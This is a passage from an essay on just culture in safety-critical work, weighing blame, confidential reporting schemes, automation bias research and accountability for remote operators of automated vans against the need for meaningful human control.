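The fourth question is the substitution test, which puts a similarly trained person in the place of the one who made the error. In the Qantas version, the investigator asks colleagues whether they could have made the same or a similar error in the circumstances, and if they say yes, blame is inappropriate. Dekker describes an anaesthetist who reached into a drawer for the drug that reverses paralysis and picked up the paralysing drug, which was beside it in a vial with the same yellow label and cap. His colleagues told him that it had happened to them too. By this test he should not be blamed, and his colleagues' answer also shows that the drawer was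 a hazard nobody had spoken up about.

The remote operator meant to silence the warning but not to hurt anyone, and he was sober. He knew the manual, so his case depends on the third question, especially whether a procedure that wastes two hours a week is "workable". On a strict reading, the substitution test does not apply to him, because it is for people who did not knowingly break a rule. That seems to be a flaw in the decision tree. If every operator in the control centre was silencing this warning by Wednesday, that is important evidence about the job, and the investigator has to consider it under the question about common practice instead.

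David Marx's method is simpler. He sorts conduct by what the person chose to do, and each category has its own response.

| Category | A version of the silenced warning | Response |
|---|---|---|
| Human error: the person did not intend the act | He tries to open the camera view and presses "silence" by mistake | Console him, and move the buttons apart |
| At-risk behaviour: the person does not see the risk, or wrongly thinks it justified | He silences the warning because he is sure it is false again | Coach him, and repair the warning |
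| Recklessness: the person consciously disregards a substantial and unjustifiable risk | He has just watched the van drive through deep mud, and silences the warning to get to lunch | Discipline him |

The operator in the original story belongs in the middle row. After forty false warnings, he was right to think the next one was probably false too. Laplace's rule of succession, a simple formula for estimating chances from a run of results, gives a 1 in 42 probability that the forty-first warning was genuine. That is too high to ignore when a genuine warning means the van cannot detect what is beside it.

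An advantage of Marx's categories is that the response does not depend on the injury, so the operator needs the same coaching whether or not there was a cyclist. But the categories can be hard to apply, because at-risk behaviour and recklessness can look identical on a recording, and often only the operator knows what he believed when he pressed the button.

### Asking who was hurt

Restorative just culture starts from the harm. *Retributive and Restorative Just Cultures*, a chapter of Dekker's book on just culture, contrasts it with the retributive approach, in which an organisation asks which rule the person broke, how serious the breach was and what the consequences should be. In a checklist for organisations, Dekker (2024) instead asks who is hurt, what they need and whose obligation it is to meet that need.

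The cyclist is hurt, and she needs treatment, money for the weeks when she cannot work, and an explanation. The operator may be suffering too, and Dekker calls someone in his position a second victim. The operator might need time off, somebody to talk to, and colleagues who do not treat him as a liability. He has an obligation to say honestly what he did, and perhaps to meet the cyclist if she wants that. The company has to compensate her and repair the warning. The people involved work out these obligations together, which gives the other operators a chance to say that they stopped believing the warning days ago.

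This deals with more of the damage than either of the other methods, neither of which includes the cyclist. But it gives the company less guidance on what to do with somebody dangerous. If the operator silenced the warning to get to lunch and would do it again, an honest conversation is not enough. Dekker could answer that the company owes other cyclists a reliable operator and must take him off the job to meet that obligation. That is a good answer, although the operator will experience his removal as a punishment even if the company calls it something else.

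### Who draws the line

Reason, in *Achieving a safe culture*, wanted the line between acceptable and unacceptable behaviour to be clearly drawn and understood. Dekker thinks this is impossible. He sees culpability as a judgement that people make afterwards, rather than a property of the act like its date or place. That judgement depends on the questions they ask.

One of Dekker's examples is a British surgeon in New Zealand who faced manslaughter charges after three patients died. The deaths could also be described as a failure to check surgeons from abroad, or as the result of a hospital giving him medical students as assistants because it had no regular junior staff. Each description suggests a different remedy. Dekker finds the same problem in the decision tree. Investigators must first decide what a "deficiency" in training is, and anyone who calls a shortcut a "violation" has already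 assumed that the rule was right and the worker wrong.

A 2013 rail crash near Santiago de Compostela shows how much context can change the description of someone's conduct. Cromie recounts that the driver was going at twice the speed limit, had been on his phone, and had reportedly boasted of the speeds he reached in trains. Four days after the crash, he faced 79 counts of homicide. But the calls came from a railway inspector, and the speeds he had boasted of were normal and permitted on high-speed lines. The track operator had not installed equipment to limit the train's speed, and its safety director faced charges only in 2017.

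Cromie, who published a study of culpability judgements with Bott in 2016, also describes how aircraft maintenance staff at one company judged invented cases. In one case George, a junior technician, uses an unapproved tool and damages a part, which costs the company $200,000. The possible responses run from no discipline to dismissal. Further details count in George's favour: the company stocked only one approved tool, he would have had to wait an hour for it, senior colleagues often used the unapproved one, and his manager had told him to finish the job before the manager got back.

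Cromie concludes that the staff reasoned in line with just culture, but that the level of discipline they started from varied with their site, region, role and experience. Staff in North America favoured harsher discipline than staff in Europe, and operational staff were harsher than managers. His presentation doesn't give the size of these differences, so they may be small. Still, they suggest that a panel of the operator's colleagues would not necessarily be more lenient than his boss. In *Perceptions of Just Culture Between Pilots and Managers*, Schuit and Scott (2021) surveyed and interviewed staff at airlines in the EU, the Middle East and the Asia/Pacific region, and also found that pilots and managers see the line differently.

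Outcome bias also shifts where people draw the line, because they judge the same action more harshly when it ends badly. Hindsight makes this worse. Braun (2026), in *Just Culture and the Psychology of Failure*, notes that the critical piece of information is easy to pick out afterwards. After a crash preceded by forty-one warnings, for example, the last warning is obviously the one that mattered, even though it sounded exactly like the other forty at the time.

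This shows that drawing the line takes judgement, which Dekker agrees people can exercise, but it does not show that the judgements are arbitrary. Several descriptions of the New Zealand deaths can be true at once, including that a professional college had found seven of the surgeon's cases incompetently managed.

An organisation can also make its judgements fairer by deciding in advance who makes them. *Just culture* (Dekker and Breakey, 2016) distinguishes substantive justice (fair rules), procedural justice (a fair way of applying them) and restorative justice. A fair procedure for the remote operator would include a right of appeal and an independent panel with at least one member who has done his job. His manager should not be on the panel, because she may have set the deadlines that made him hurry. The panel could also judge his actions before it is told about the cyclist, which would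 remove much of the outcome bias.

Some people in aviation, such as Tony Licu, a head of safety at EUROCONTROL, which coordinates European air traffic, find all this too elaborate. In HindSight's *Just Culture…Revisited* (2023), he complains about the "flow diagrams and substitution tests" that organisations invent, and says just culture means being fair to people and doing the right thing. His complaint is reasonable where managers follow a flow chart mechanically, but telling managers to be fair doesn't help much when they are angry about a crash and already sure whose fault it was.

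### When the policy becomes a punishment

A company can use a just culture policy to punish people. The decision tree ends in boxes with names like "reckless violation", and a manager who reaches one can present the discipline as the result of a procedure instead of her own choice. *Managing accidents using retributive justice mechanisms: When the just culture policy gets done to you* (Heraghty, Rae and Dekker, 2020) examines how the people involved in five workplace accidents perceived this kind of treatment. It concludes that the treatment harmed their mental health and the organisation's learning and performance.

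Five cases, all involving retributive methods, can show how such a policy does damage, but not how often it does so or whether the same workers would have fared better without any policy. A company that wants to punish people can do so with or without a decision tree. Even so, it would be sensible to keep the people who analyse an accident for its lessons out of decisions about discipline. Dekker recommends for this reason that a separate safety department handle incidents.

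Heraghty, Dekker and Rae (2021), in *Modifying an accident process and its justice system*, followed an organisation that introduced a restorative process. They found that the process could improve honesty, engagement and learning, but the organisation eventually ended it.

A company cannot make the final decision on what counts as gross negligence. Dekker points out that an earlier European directive required states not to take legal action against people who filed reports, except for gross negligence, which each state's courts would define. The 2014 regulation that replaced it describes the exceptions more fully but remains subject to national criminal law. An operator whose employer thanks him for an honest report could therefore still face prosecution. This risk seems hard to eliminate entirely, because a company allowed to decide whether its own staff were grossly negligent would have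 an interest in clearing them.

### What automation does to the tests

The substitution test works best in an established profession. Many pilots have had similar training, so an investigator can ask what a competent one would have done. A remote van operator may have only twenty colleagues, who all started last year and learned the job from the same person. Their answers might show only what the company tolerates. Ordinary drivers are not the operator's peers, since they have never watched several vans on a screen and may not know how hard that is.

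Experiments can partly take the place of peers in the substitution test. In the test-track studies by Trent Victor and colleagues, 28% of drivers crashed into an object they were looking at. A driver who did the same on a public road could pass or fail the test, depending on its wording. She passes if the investigator asks whether a peer *could* have made the same error, as in the Qantas version, but fails if he asks whether a typical peer *would* have made it, because most drivers in the studies avoided the object.

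"Could" is the better word for deciding on punishment. If more than a quarter of attentive people fail at a task, the company should change the task. But taken literally, "could" excuses almost anything, so an investigator should find out what share of people fail instead of settling for a yes or no. The van company could put operators from another firm in a simulator for a week, give them forty false warnings and then a real one, and count how many check the real one. Asking its own operators after the crash gives much weaker evidence, because they already know the forty-first warning was real.

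It also becomes unclear what counts as a violation when a procedure assumes a working machine. Checking every warning makes sense if the sensor raises a false alarm once a month. If it raises forty a week, an operator who skips some checks is breaking a rule written for a more reliable sensor. In other cases, following the rule would do harm. If the manual requires an operator to let a van finish a turn before he intervenes, and he can see that the van has not detected a pedestrian, he ought to break the rule.

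Software updates cause a similar problem for the European definition. An update can change a van's behaviour overnight, but the operator's training and experience are still based on the old version. If the company did not tell him what had changed, a mistake caused by his old habits is commensurate with his training, however experienced he is.

Dekker warns against giving operators too little authority to decide what to do and then holding them accountable for the result. The van company could avoid this by stating what an operator may do when the machine does not work as described in the manual. For example, it could let him send the van back to the depot after three false warnings from the same sensor. Without a rule like that, he can only keep stopping the van for nothing or break the procedure. The control centre's computers presumably logged all forty false warnings, so the investigator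 should also apply the substitution test to whoever was responsible for reading that log. The investigator would ask other engineers whether they could have left the warning as it was.

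## Whether protecting people who report errors improves safety

The safety argument for a just culture is that it gives organisations information they would not otherwise get. It has five steps:

1. Operators notice many faults before those faults cause an accident.
2. Fear of punishment stops some operators from reporting what they notice.
3. If an organisation protects people who report, they report more.
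4. Organisations use the reports to make repairs, and the repairs prevent accidents.
5. The repairs prevent more harm than people cause by fearing punishment less.

There is good evidence that people report more errors when they are protected, but much less that protection makes accidents rarer. There is very little evidence about any harm from weaker deterrence.

### What operators notice

On 1 December 1974, TWA Flight 514 hit a mountaintop on its approach to Dulles Airport in Virginia, killing everyone on board. The crew had misunderstood a clearance from air traffic control and descended too early. NASA's *50 Years of Turning Safety Reports Into Safer Skies* (2026) recounts that another airline's crew had misunderstood the same clearance in the same place six weeks earlier and narrowly missed the mountaintop. That airline told its own pilots about the incident, but no system existed for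 telling pilots at other airlines.

The case shows that operators can discover a fault before it kills anyone. It is not evidence that fear keeps them silent, because the first crew's experience did reach their colleagues. But, as at the invented van company, the information did not reach the people who needed it, so protecting reporters would not have helped.

Operators also cannot report what they don't notice, and automation can make them notice less. In *Automation*, Skitka had 80 students do a simplified flying task in which they had to respond to 100 events, such as a gauge entering its red zone. Half had a computer aid that announced most events but failed to announce six. On average, students with the aid missed 2.44 of those six events, while students without it missed 0.18. The aid did raise correct responses overall, from about 84 to 89. But a student who missed a gauge because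 the aid missed it could not have reported that the aid had failed. Organisations therefore need recordings and tests as well as reports.

### Why people stay silent

In 2018 the US Agency for Healthcare Research and Quality published survey results from about 380,000 staff at 630 hospitals. The survey asked whether staff felt their mistakes were held against them and whether they worried that mistakes would go into their personnel files. On average, only 47% of the answers to these questions were reassuring. More than half of the staff had filed no reports in the previous year.

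The survey shows that many hospital staff are worried, but not that worry stops them from reporting. Some presumably had nothing to report. A 2012 study by the inspector general of the US health department suggests another reason. Hospital reporting systems had picked up only about 14% of the events that harmed patients in the government's Medicare programme. According to the hospitals' managers, staff had not realised that most of the missing events should be reported. Roughly a quarter of all the events were of a kind that staff usually reported but this time had not, and fear might explain some of those. A hospital that promises not to punish anyone may therefore get few extra reports until it also explains which events staff should report.

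In aviation, the evidence on fear of reporting is mostly the opinion of experienced people. EUROCONTROL (2022) describes growing concern among air traffic professionals that the courts make staff afraid to report incidents, particularly those for which they were partly responsible. The safety consultant Mohan Ranganathan told the New Indian Express journalist Lalitha that Indian pilots cannot report freely because any call they make can be tracked, and that he wants an anonymous system like the American one. He also called for harsher punishment of pilots who fail alcohol tests, so supporting protection for reporters does not require favouring leniency in general.

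### What American pilots get for reporting

After the TWA crash, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) set up a reporting programme and asked NASA to run it. *NASA seeks input on aviation safety program*, from the American pilots' association AOPA, quotes the FAA as explaining that its own enforcement role would discourage people from trusting the programme. The programme, called the Aviation Safety Reporting System, began in April 1976. Its analysts include retired controllers and mechanics, and NASA does not let them work for the FAA or an airline at the same time.

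FAA's *Aviation Safety Reporting Program* (2021) sets out two protections. The first is confidentiality. NASA removes the names from each report, and the FAA may not use the report to punish anyone. The second is a waiver, for cases where the FAA finds out about a violation in some other way. It may still record the violation, but it will not fine the person or suspend their licence if all of these conditions hold:

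- The violation was inadvertent.
- It did not involve a crime, an accident or a lack of competence.
- The FAA has not found the person in violation of its rules in the previous five years.
- The person sent NASA a report within 10 days of the violation, or of the time when they should have become aware of it.

These terms preserve much of the deterrence, because a pilot who breaks a rule on purpose gets no waiver, and one with a recent violation on record cannot rely on a report to keep his licence.

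Excluding accidents is harder to defend on grounds of fairness. If the same terms applied to the vans, the supervisor who braked in time could get a waiver, while an equally attentive colleague who hit someone could not. The exclusion makes some sense for safety, though, because investigators will hear about a crash anyway but may never hear about a close call unless somebody reports it.

Pilots and others have filed over 2.3 million reports, and now generally file more than 10,000 a month. Self-interest explains part of this. In AOPA's *NASA’s potentially complicating caveat*, a lawyer for pilots says he and his colleagues frequently recommend filing because of the waiver. The FAA acknowledges that some people file to reduce their culpability, though it thinks this is becoming less common. The waiver encourages reporting, as intended, but it probably attracts more reports of mistakes that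 somebody else might have noticed than of mistakes nobody saw.

The reports have other weaknesses. Flight recorders show that even senior pilots often misjudge how far their aircraft dropped in turbulence. NASA's *ASRS Database Online* warns that NASA does not verify the reports. The reports also come disproportionately from some jobs. In February 2026, airline and air taxi pilots sent 4,695 of the 8,846 reports, while mechanics sent 260.

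The American figures also cannot show how many of these people would have reported without protection, because there is no comparable period before the protection began.

### Denmark before and after 2001

In 2001 Denmark's parliament ordered a new system for reporting aviation incidents, and the law took effect that August. SKYbrary's *Flight Safety Reporting in Denmark* describes the system as compulsory, strictly non-punitive and strictly confidential, and says that breaching the confidentiality is an offence. Two years later, Denmark told ICAO, the UN's aviation agency, that there had been "a clear improvement in reporting".

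According to Peter Nørbjerg, who headed incident investigation at the Danish air traffic control company Naviair, controllers filed 980 reports in the first year, compared with 15 the year before. Reports of aircraft flying closer together than the rules allow rose from 15 to between 40 and 50.

Most of the 980 reports must have concerned lesser matters that controllers may not have thought worth reporting before. The smaller increase, in reports of aircraft coming too close, is more informative. These events are serious and well defined, and their real frequency is unlikely to have tripled in a year, so Danish controllers had probably been leaving most of them unreported.

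Denmark changed several things at once, so the figures can't isolate the effect of immunity. Some controllers may have reported because the law required it, and others because they trusted the confidentiality. But a duty to report something only the controller knows about is hard to enforce. I can only guess, but I think the duty mattered less than the protection.

Neither figure shows that flying in Denmark became safer. Accident statistics could hardly have shown it either, because serious accidents are so rare. If a country averages one serious accident per decade, it has a 37% chance of having none in a given decade, even if nothing has improved.

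### Mersey Care

Kaur and colleagues published the best-known study of restorative just culture in 2019. They interviewed staff at Mersey Care, a public health trust in the Liverpool area that provides community and mental health services, and collected data on costs, suspensions and absence. The trust had adopted a restorative approach in 2016.

After the change, the trust suspended and dismissed fewer people, and staff reported more adverse events. Sickness absence kept rising, but more slowly. Salary costs fell by about £4 million a year, and legal and termination costs by about £1 million. The researchers assumed that the new approach accounted for half of these savings, which gives a benefit of £2.5 million a year, or about 1% of the trust's total costs.

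The study had no control group, so other changes at the trust could explain any of these results. The 50% share is an assumption rather than a finding. The fall in suspensions is weak evidence of success because the policy was largely to suspend fewer people. The authors included Dekker, who had developed the approach, and the trust's chief executive.

The study does not show that patients came to less harm. To find out whether they do, a trust could introduce the approach on some wards a year before others and have outsiders review a sample of patient records from both groups, counting harm whether or not staff had reported it.

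### More reports or fewer accidents

The number of reports is a poor measure of safety because it can rise when people become more honest or when they make more mistakes. The Air Charter Safety Foundation (ACSF), which runs a voluntary reporting scheme for American charter operators, counted 2,079 reports in 2025 (*2025 ASAP Annual Safety Overview*). It treats the decline in reports as encouraging but promises to check that people are not simply tired of reporting. It gave both better safety and lower participation as possible reasons for an earlier dip (AIN, 2025). ACSF's *ASAP Mid Year Safety Review* (2026) concludes that the data show where risk is concentrated but not how much it has changed. That seems right, and it applies to most reporting schemes.

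NASA once tried to measure how often unsafe events happened by surveying pilots instead of waiting for them to report. But the National Academies found that many of the answers were implausibly large and that pilots tended to round their numbers.

Some reports lead to changes. NASA says its reporting system contributed considerably to the "sterile cockpit" rule of 1981, which bans non-essential activity in the cockpit during critical parts of a flight. NASA has also sent more than 8,150 alerts to organisations that could correct a hazard, about one for every 280 reports. But an alert is only a request to look into a problem, and NASA says the number of accidents prevented is unknowable.

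Johnsen and Park count open reporting among the reasons aviation is so safe. It probably helped, but airlines also got better aircraft, training and collision warnings over the same decades, and no one has separated the effects.

### Does accountability make people more careful?

Some experiments suggest that accountability reduces automation bias, which seems to count against protecting people who report errors. In a 2000 study by Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick, students did a simulated flying task with an imperfect computer aid, and some expected to have to justify their performance afterwards. Those accountable for their overall performance or for the accuracy of their decisions missed fewer events that the aid failed to announce, and followed fewer of its wrong instructions.

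*Does Accountability and an Automation Decision Aid's Reliability Affect Human Performance* supports the same conclusion. In that study, 52 students identified targets in a simulated combat task, with an aid that was right either 60% or 80% of the time. Students with the less reliable aid made more errors, but this difference disappeared among those the researchers held accountable.

Other results are less encouraging. *Automation bias*, by Mosier, Skitka and colleagues, reports that imposing accountability on professional pilots had no significant effect. Pilots who said they felt accountable did make fewer errors, but the researchers found this only in a later analysis of the data, and careful pilots may simply be more likely to feel accountable. In *Check the box!* (2023), people chose between job candidates with help from an AI system. Telling them they were responsible for the decision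 did not make them check the system's output more thoroughly, but telling them the system could make errors did. Hall (2015) notes that accountability has sometimes reduced people's biases and sometimes amplified them.

A 1999 review by Jennifer Lerner and Philip Tetlock helps explain these mixed results. They concluded that accountability improves thinking mainly when people know in advance that they will have to explain how they reached a decision, and when the listener is well informed, cares about accuracy and has not revealed an opinion. People tend to say what they know the listener wants to hear.

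Just culture allows this kind of accountability. The students in the 2000 experiment expected to explain themselves but not to lose their jobs, and Dekker wants people to give an account of what they did. The van company could ask its supervisors to discuss a few randomly chosen interventions each week with an experienced colleague, whether or not anything had gone wrong. If a manager could dismiss supervisors for their answers, they would have a reason to say whatever sounded best.

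These experiments lasted only hours, so they can't show whether people stay careful for months. They also did not test punishment, so they are not evidence that punishment fails.

### What deterrence is worth

Punishment cannot deter a slip, because nobody decides to press the wrong button. But it can influence decisions that make errors more likely, such as staying up late before a shift or skipping a check. A policy that excuses ordinary carelessness therefore probably loses some deterrence.

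If protecting people who report errors makes staff less careful, it improves safety only when the reports lead to repairs that remove more danger than the lost care adds. Suppose a van company averages 1,000 close calls and one accident a year. It stops punishing honest errors, its supervisors become slightly less careful, and close calls and accidents both rise by 5%, to 1,050 and 1.05. If the new reports lead to a repair that removes a tenth of the danger, accidents fall to about 0.95 a year, fewer than before the policy. If the company files the reports but repairs nothing, accidents stay at 1.05 a year.

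Nobody knows the real numbers, and they surely differ between industries. But the example shows that the case for protecting people who report errors depends on whether the company fixes the problems they report. A company that asks for protected reports and ignores them has the drawbacks of protection without the safety benefit, and its staff will presumably stop reporting.

Recording also makes companies less dependent on people reporting their own errors. A pilot may be the only person who knows about a mistake, so if pilots fear punishment, no one else may ever learn of it. An automated van records when its supervisor brakes and where she is looking, so the company will learn about most close calls even if she doesn't report them. It still needs her to explain why they happened.

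### How reports can improve control

Suppose a remote operator orders a van to stop, but it keeps moving for four seconds. The company's log records when she sent the command and when the van stopped. Only the operator can report that she sent the command twice because nothing on her screen showed that the van had received it. A designer who learns this can add a confirmation to the screen, which will give the next operator more control.

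NASA credits its aviation reporting system with helping to change the name of the second pilot's role from "pilot not flying" to "pilot monitoring". The change is small, but the new name makes clear that supervision is a task, whereas the old one suggested that the pilot had nothing to do.

Johnsen and Park include this in their account of meaningful human control, which they see as the result of a continuous cycle. Designers first create a system that people can control. The organisation then maintains that control in operation, for example by managing workload and dealing with conditions that make errors more likely. When something goes wrong, investigators set out the events in order and establish what each person perceived, understood and expected. They then examine working conditions and safeguards, and finally the design, including whether anyone tested it with users. They report their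 findings back to the designers.

In the invented crash, such an investigation would start with the supervisor's late braking, then examine the two seconds she had to react, and then the decision to send vans down streets lined with parked lorries.

The cycle is mostly a recommendation. Johnsen and Park derived it from existing research, accident cases, interviews and workshops with experts, and did not compare organisations that follow it with organisations that don't. They cite outside support for some parts, namely a systematic review that backs their ranking of safety measures and a study which found that regulation has a lasting effect on companies' willingness to consider human factors. That willingness does not necessarily lead to fewer accidents.

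The paper makes a weaker case for its claim about design. It cites estimates that poor design causes 40 to 50% of accidents, but then adopts 80% as a starting assumption after a discussion with the design expert Don Norman. It rejects the common claim that human error causes 80% of shipping accidents as having no scientific basis, and its own 80% figure should be rejected for the same reason.

Johnsen and Park also say that an organisation must choose between looking for knowledge and looking for scapegoats. If they mean that nobody may investigate misconduct, the American aviation system is a counterexample, because NASA collects the reports while the FAA still enforces the rules.

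Their own material also shows that the cycle can easily break down after people have identified a problem. A 2004 paper on Norwegian audits of offshore oil and gas installations described poor alarm handling, and the regulator had already published guidelines. Ten years later, a review of North Sea control rooms found that alarm problems persisted. The Norwegian regulator audited alarms again in 2021 and 2022 and criticized all but one of the installations it audited. The industry had known about the problem for years, so more reports would probably not have solved it.

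Companies could test the cycle more directly by measuring control instead of waiting for accidents. The van company could put supervisors in a simulator, have the software miss a pedestrian, and count how many brake in time. After acting on their reports, it could repeat the test with supervisors who had not taken the first one. This would show within weeks whether the reports had given people more control, though it would not prove that the streets had become safer.

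## Where the two requirements conflict, and whom just culture should protect

A just culture can improve human control because operators who feel safe to report can tell designers where their control is weak. The two requirements conflict when someone has to answer for a harm, because the tracing condition requires a person who will answer for the system, and in a just culture that same person has been promised that they won't be punished for an honest error.

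### Answering for a mistake without being punished

Suppose the van company appoints a chief engineer to meet the tracing condition. She knows the software well, approves each new version and agrees to answer for it. One version contains an error that any careful engineer could have made, and a van injures somebody as a result. If the company punishes her, other engineers will keep their doubts to themselves, and few people will want her job. But if she faces no consequences, her agreement to answer for the software seems to have meant little.

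The usual solution is to separate being answerable from being punishable. An answerable person has to explain what she did and why, help to put it right, and apologise if she owes an apology. A punished person loses pay, a job, a licence or her liberty because she did wrong. The tracing condition requires answerability and just culture limits punishment, so a company can satisfy both. ICAO's *Retributive vs Restorative Just Culture*, a set of slides for a May 2026 workshop, similarly advises organisations to work with people's accounts of how they contributed to a failure instead of punishing them. It also warns that no single account adequately describes a complex event.

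American law already partly separates compensating victims from punishing the person who erred. In March 2026 an Air Canada Express plane landing at LaGuardia Airport in New York hit a fire truck, and both pilots died. A controller had apparently cleared the truck to cross the runway, and on a recording someone who seems to be the same controller says "I messed up". The Straits Times' *Can the US government be held liable for the LaGuardia Airport collision?* explains that victims cannot sue federal employees personally for negligence at work, but can claim against the government for it. The pilots' families can therefore seek compensation without bankrupting the controller. The immunity covers only civil claims, so the controller could still face discipline or criminal charges.

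In practice the separation is difficult because an explanation is also evidence. If the chief engineer says "I saw one test fail and took it for a fluke", her colleagues can learn from it, but a prosecutor can also use it. An apology can have the same effect. The separation protects her only if somebody controls who receives what she says.

Answering for a crash can also become too easy, since a manager could apologise every time and change nothing. The company therefore needs to be able to punish people for lying, refusing to explain or failing to make a repair they promised, even when it does not punish the original error.

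Just culture still allows people to blame the chief engineer for gross negligence or a deliberate violation, and she does not deserve punishment for an honest error. A philosopher might otherwise object that this approach gives up too much, since the tracing condition comes from a theory about when people deserve praise and blame, and a chief engineer whom nobody could ever blame would be little more than a spokesperson. The two requirements are therefore mostly compatible as a matter of fairness, but they still conflict over information.

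### Safety investigators and courts

Aviation has detailed international rules for this conflict in annexes to the Chicago Convention, the treaty that created ICAO. The central rule of Annex 13 is that the sole objective of an accident investigation is to prevent accidents, and that it is "not the purpose of this activity to apportion blame or liability". The international federation of air traffic controllers' associations quotes this rule in its own policy (IFATCA, 2026).

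Annex 13 also limits when investigators may pass on material such as cockpit voice recordings, statements people made to them, private and medical information, and their own opinions. A state may release this material for purposes other than the investigation only if a designated authority decides that the benefit outweighs the likely damage to this investigation and future ones. Annex 19, on safety management, extends similar protection to information that people supply before any accident, especially in voluntary reports. It allows exceptions, for example where the facts suggest gross negligence, wilful misconduct or a crime.

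These protections are weaker than they sound, because a national authority does the weighing under national law. States can also depart from the rules altogether. ICAO's *Adoption of Amendment 2 to Annex 19* (2025) notes that its standards do not bind a state where that state has notified ICAO of a difference. A pilot who talks to investigators therefore needs to know which country's law applies.

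If the van company had to follow similar rules, the investigators would keep the supervisor's statement to themselves. The police could still examine the van, collect footage from street cameras and interview her separately, and she could refuse to answer them. But the annexes apply only to civil aviation, so she has this protection only if national law provides it.

Prosecutors reasonably complain that such rules can keep the best evidence from them. When both pilots are dead, the voice recording may be the only record of what they said. Investigators also tend to have the technical expertise, so a prosecutor who has to investigate from scratch may make little progress. It is also not obvious why pilots should get protection that lorry drivers do not.

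Victims' families object instead that Annex 13 leaves out the question they care about most. Online Khabar's *हवाई दुर्घटनामा फौजदारी अनुसन्धान* (2026), an article on criminal investigations of air crashes, discusses recent disasters in Nepal and India, after each of which people asked whether the cause was bad luck, serious negligence or deliberate wrongdoing. The article argues that an inquiry should both prevent the next crash and hold people legally accountable for criminal negligence or deliberate wrongdoing.

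The case for criminal trials is strongest for deliberate acts. Online Khabar lists tampering with maintenance procedures, falsifying airworthiness certificates, knowingly breaking safety rules and manipulating flight recorder data. A promise of confidentiality will not persuade a forger to confess, but the police can search his office for evidence. A trial also gives victims public recognition that someone wronged them, and it gives the accused a proper chance to reply, which a newspaper headline does not. The accused does not have to be a pilot. American prosecutors charged a maintenance company after the crash of ValuJet Flight 592 in 1996.

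Online Khabar also argues that prosecution helps families obtain compensation. This argument is weaker because the LaGuardia families can claim from the government without a conviction. If compensation did depend on one, families would have a financial reason to want someone convicted.

Defenders of just culture can accept trials for forgery, since they never proposed to protect it. The dispute is about gross negligence, because nobody can tell whether negligence was gross without an investigation. Opening a criminal inquiry after every fatal crash makes suspects of the surviving operators just when investigators most need them to talk, but prosecutors who wait for obvious signs of a crime will miss some crimes. Online Khabar accepts part of this worry, reporting that human error plays some part in over 70% of air accidents but is often tied to weak systems, inadequate training, fatigue or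 failures of regulation.

American practice accepts the risk of missing some crimes. On 6 September 2026 an Amazon cargo plane ran off the runway in Miami, and five people died. Prensa Libre's *¿Los pilotos del avión de Amazon accidentado en Miami tendrán proceso penal?* (2026) reports that experts interviewed by CNN think the two pilots are very unlikely to face charges, because charges would require evidence of a crime. The National Transportation Safety Board, which is investigating, does not decide legal liability. Its reports can still conclude that a pilot was responsible for an accident, and most readers will take that as blame.

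A reasonable compromise would give prosecutors the wreckage, the instrument readings and the company's documents, but not what people told the safety investigators. A judge could release the statements if the other evidence already pointed to gross negligence. Some guilty people would escape conviction under this rule, and the state should tell victims' families so plainly. It should also give them a full account of what happened before the press gets one.

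Training prosecutors may help a little. HindSight reports that EUROCONTROL started a course for prosecutors and aviation experts about a decade before 2023. A prosecutor who has learned how controllers work is presumably better at recognising an ordinary error, although families could fairly ask whether anyone runs a course for families.

### Recordings that can help or harm the operator

The conflict over information begins long before a crash. The van company can use its recordings of supervisors to check whether they have time to brake, but the same recordings show them yawning, eating and checking their phones.

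*The future of Just Culture with AI Investigation Tools* (Vink, 2023) gives a good example of both uses. Vink, who leads work on human performance at Austria's air traffic control provider, Austro Control, shows in her slides how AI can combine data on traffic, workload, sleep and rosters to explain why a controller became overloaded. In one example, frequent roster changes lead to overtime and last-minute duties, so the right staff are not available. Supervisors then split busy airspace between controllers too late, and one controller has too much to handle.

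An investigator who only interviewed the controller would probably have missed the roster. Vink adds that in up to 80% of occurrences, people did not know they had made an error. The slides cite no source for this figure, but if it is even roughly right, operators could not report most of their errors however well they were protected, and recordings are the only way to find them.

But the analysis also found that controllers with inconsistent performance sleep worse. A manager could use that finding to improve the roster, or to decide whom not to promote. Vink acknowledges that people can react with suspicion and hostility to a tool that exposes their mistakes. She proposes building trust by being open about how the tools work, putting safety ahead of efficiency, and applying just culture policies to everyone, including people who do not work on the front line.

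Trust is worth building, but it doesn't protect supervisors reliably, because managers change. A new manager who wants to get rid of a supervisor can find grounds if there is enough footage. If the supervisor looks away for a few seconds once an hour, a month with 150 working hours contains 150 lapses. A colleague on better terms with the manager will have just as many, but the manager can search only the supervisor's footage and build a disciplinary record out of normal lapses in attention.

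The company should therefore decide in advance who may see the recordings and for what purpose. A safety team could hold them and give managers only figures for the whole group, such as how often supervisors look away after three hours. The team could delete most of the footage after a fixed period. An independent panel could release a clip in defined circumstances, for example when it appears to show someone drunk at work.

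A complete ban on acting on recordings would go too far. If recordings show that a supervisor falls asleep on every night shift, the safety team should take her off the road, even though she did not report it herself, and find out whether she is ill or the shifts are too long. Discipline is a separate question, and usually she won't deserve it.

Recording should also cover managers and executives, who have more power than operators. Logs could record which manager opened a fault report and what they did next. Most companies that film their operators probably do not record their executives' decisions as carefully, so after a crash there is much more evidence against the operator than against the executives.

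Aviation has not settled these questions either. ICAO's *Air Navigation Work Programme* includes a study of whether its rules for airlines need changing to protect the sources of data in their safety management systems. Amendment 2 to Annex 19, which applies from 26 November 2026, strengthens the rules on sharing safety information. It also requires certified operators of remotely piloted aircraft that fly internationally to have formal safety management. The people supervising these aircraft do much the same job as the remote van operators, and their employers will collect a lot of data about them.

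### Engineers and managers

Like European aviation law, the Just Culture Manifesto that EUROCONTROL promotes in HindSight covers more than front-line staff. It is addressed to people in all roles, including specialists and managers. The obvious reason to include engineers is that they make honest mistakes and know things nobody else does. An engineer who fears punishment will not write in an email that a test result bothers her.

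The argument against extending just culture to the people who designed the software is that they had more time. The van supervisor had two seconds, whereas the designers had months and could consult colleagues or run the test again. Their mistakes also affect every van at once. It seems odd to excuse them on the same terms as the supervisor, who had almost no chance to get it right.

That is a reason to expect more of engineers, not to exclude them from just culture's protection. The standard depends on a person's training and experience, so an experienced engineer with three months to check her work has to meet a demanding one. If she meets it and the software still fails, punishing her serves no more purpose than punishing a pilot.

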